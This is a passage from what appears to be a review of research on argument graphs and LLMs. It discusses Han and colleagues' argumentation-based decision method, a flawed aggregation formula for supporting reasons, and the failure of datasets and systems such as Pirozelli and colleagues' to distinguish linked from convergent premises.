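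Neither check would catch the mislabelled support in the bridge graph, because the graph is well formed. A program would also miss a circular argument that a debater had hidden by rewording a claim. Bąba and Chudziak propose a further check that computes the grounded extension and flags any graph whose main claim isn't accepted. They haven't implemented it, and it would also miss the mislabelled support, because C is wrongly accepted in the annotator's graph.

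### Do graphs improve a model's decisions?

In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) asked DeepSeek-V4-Flash to predict outcomes, such as who won a debate, in 2,186 yes-or-no questions from six datasets. The model was right 74.38% of the time when it answered directly. Its accuracy fell to at most 65.69% with ArgLLM, an existing method that has the model write arguments for and against an answer, rate them and compute the answer's strength from the resulting graph.

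Han and colleagues' own method reached 78.41% accuracy. It generates arguments from the perspectives of the actual speakers, starts from an estimate by a second model, Perplexity Decider, and rates each argument separately from its relation to the claim above it. Perplexity Decider alone reached 76.99%, so the argument graph added 1.4 percentage points. This small gain depended on keeping the two ratings separate. When Han and colleagues merged them, accuracy fell to 76.72%, slightly below Perplexity Decider alone.

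The formula for combining supporters treats them as independent reasons. If three supporters have strengths *v*1, *v*2 and *v*3, their combined support is 1 − (1 − *v*1)(1 − *v*2)(1 − *v*3). If each of the bridge's subclaims has a strength of 0.9, the support for C is 0.999. If the deck fails completely and S2 drops to 0, the support for C is still 0.99. A claim that needs all its subclaims should drop to 0 in that case, as it would if the formula multiplied the three strengths.

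For fact-checking, Han and colleagues used a different method, in which more credible pieces of evidence attack less credible ones that contradict them. The model then receives the grounded extension as the set of evidence to accept. On three datasets, this set contained all the evidence in 73%, 82% and 94% of cases, so it usually gave the model no evidence to reject.

### Joint premises in the data

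Most of this research uses labels that do not distinguish subclaims that support a claim only together (AND) from subclaims that each support it separately (OR), so it could not have detected people or models mistaking an AND for an OR. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026) has the same limitation. It compares models from Llama to GPT-5.2 on two datasets with the labels support, attack and neutral.

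| Work | What the labels or ratings describe | Separates joint premises from independent reasons? |
|---|---|---|
| Polberg and Hunter | Pairs of statements | No |
| Ought | Whole steps | No, all steps must hold |
| *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* | Pairs of arguments | No |
| *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* | Pairs of statements | No |
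| Sanayei and colleagues | Pairs of arguments | No |
| Bąba and Chudziak | The form of a whole graph | Not tested |
| Han and colleagues | Single arguments and their relations | No |

This also limits what the scores mean. Sanayei and colleagues count a relation as correct if its two arguments and its sign match, so the annotator's bridge graph would score a perfect 1.

One reason to leave the distinction out is that it is hard to draw. Stab and Gurevych, who compiled a widely used collection of annotated student essays, note in *Parsing Argumentation Structures in Persuasive Essays* (2016) that it is often ambiguous in real texts.

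In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) describe a system that uses GPT-4.1, GPT-5 or GPT-5-mini to find the statements in a text, identify the main conclusion and work down from it to the premises. A separate step then classifies premises as linked or convergent. Existing datasets didn't mark convergent arguments, so they took 42 short arguments with diagrams from a textbook.

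The system identified 80.57% of the relations correctly. If errors were independent, a system with that accuracy would get all seven arrows of the bridge graph right only 22% of the time. Two annotators gave the classification of linked and convergent premises an average of 2.85 out of 3. That score is encouraging, but the annotators accepted alternative readings, and they gave identical scores only 80% of the time, the lowest rate for any of the five qualities they rated. The terms are also easy to confuse. Pirozelli and colleagues define linked premises as those that work jointly, but the caption of their example diagram calls those premises convergent.

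The system did poorly on longer texts. For the student essays, its F1 for finding which statements are connected was below 0.01, mainly because it rarely marked exactly the same passages as the human annotators. When Pirozelli and colleagues supplied the correct passages, the F1 rose to 0.23. On medical abstracts, which are shorter, the F1 was 0.52 with the correct passages. These tests left out the step for linked and convergent premises, so there is no measure of how well that step works on anything longer than a textbook example.

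A debate protocol with an agreed aggregator avoids part of this problem, because nobody has to infer from the text whether a claim needs all its subclaims. Someone still has to notice when the subclaims are not enough to establish the claim, and the judges in Ought's experiment often missed this.
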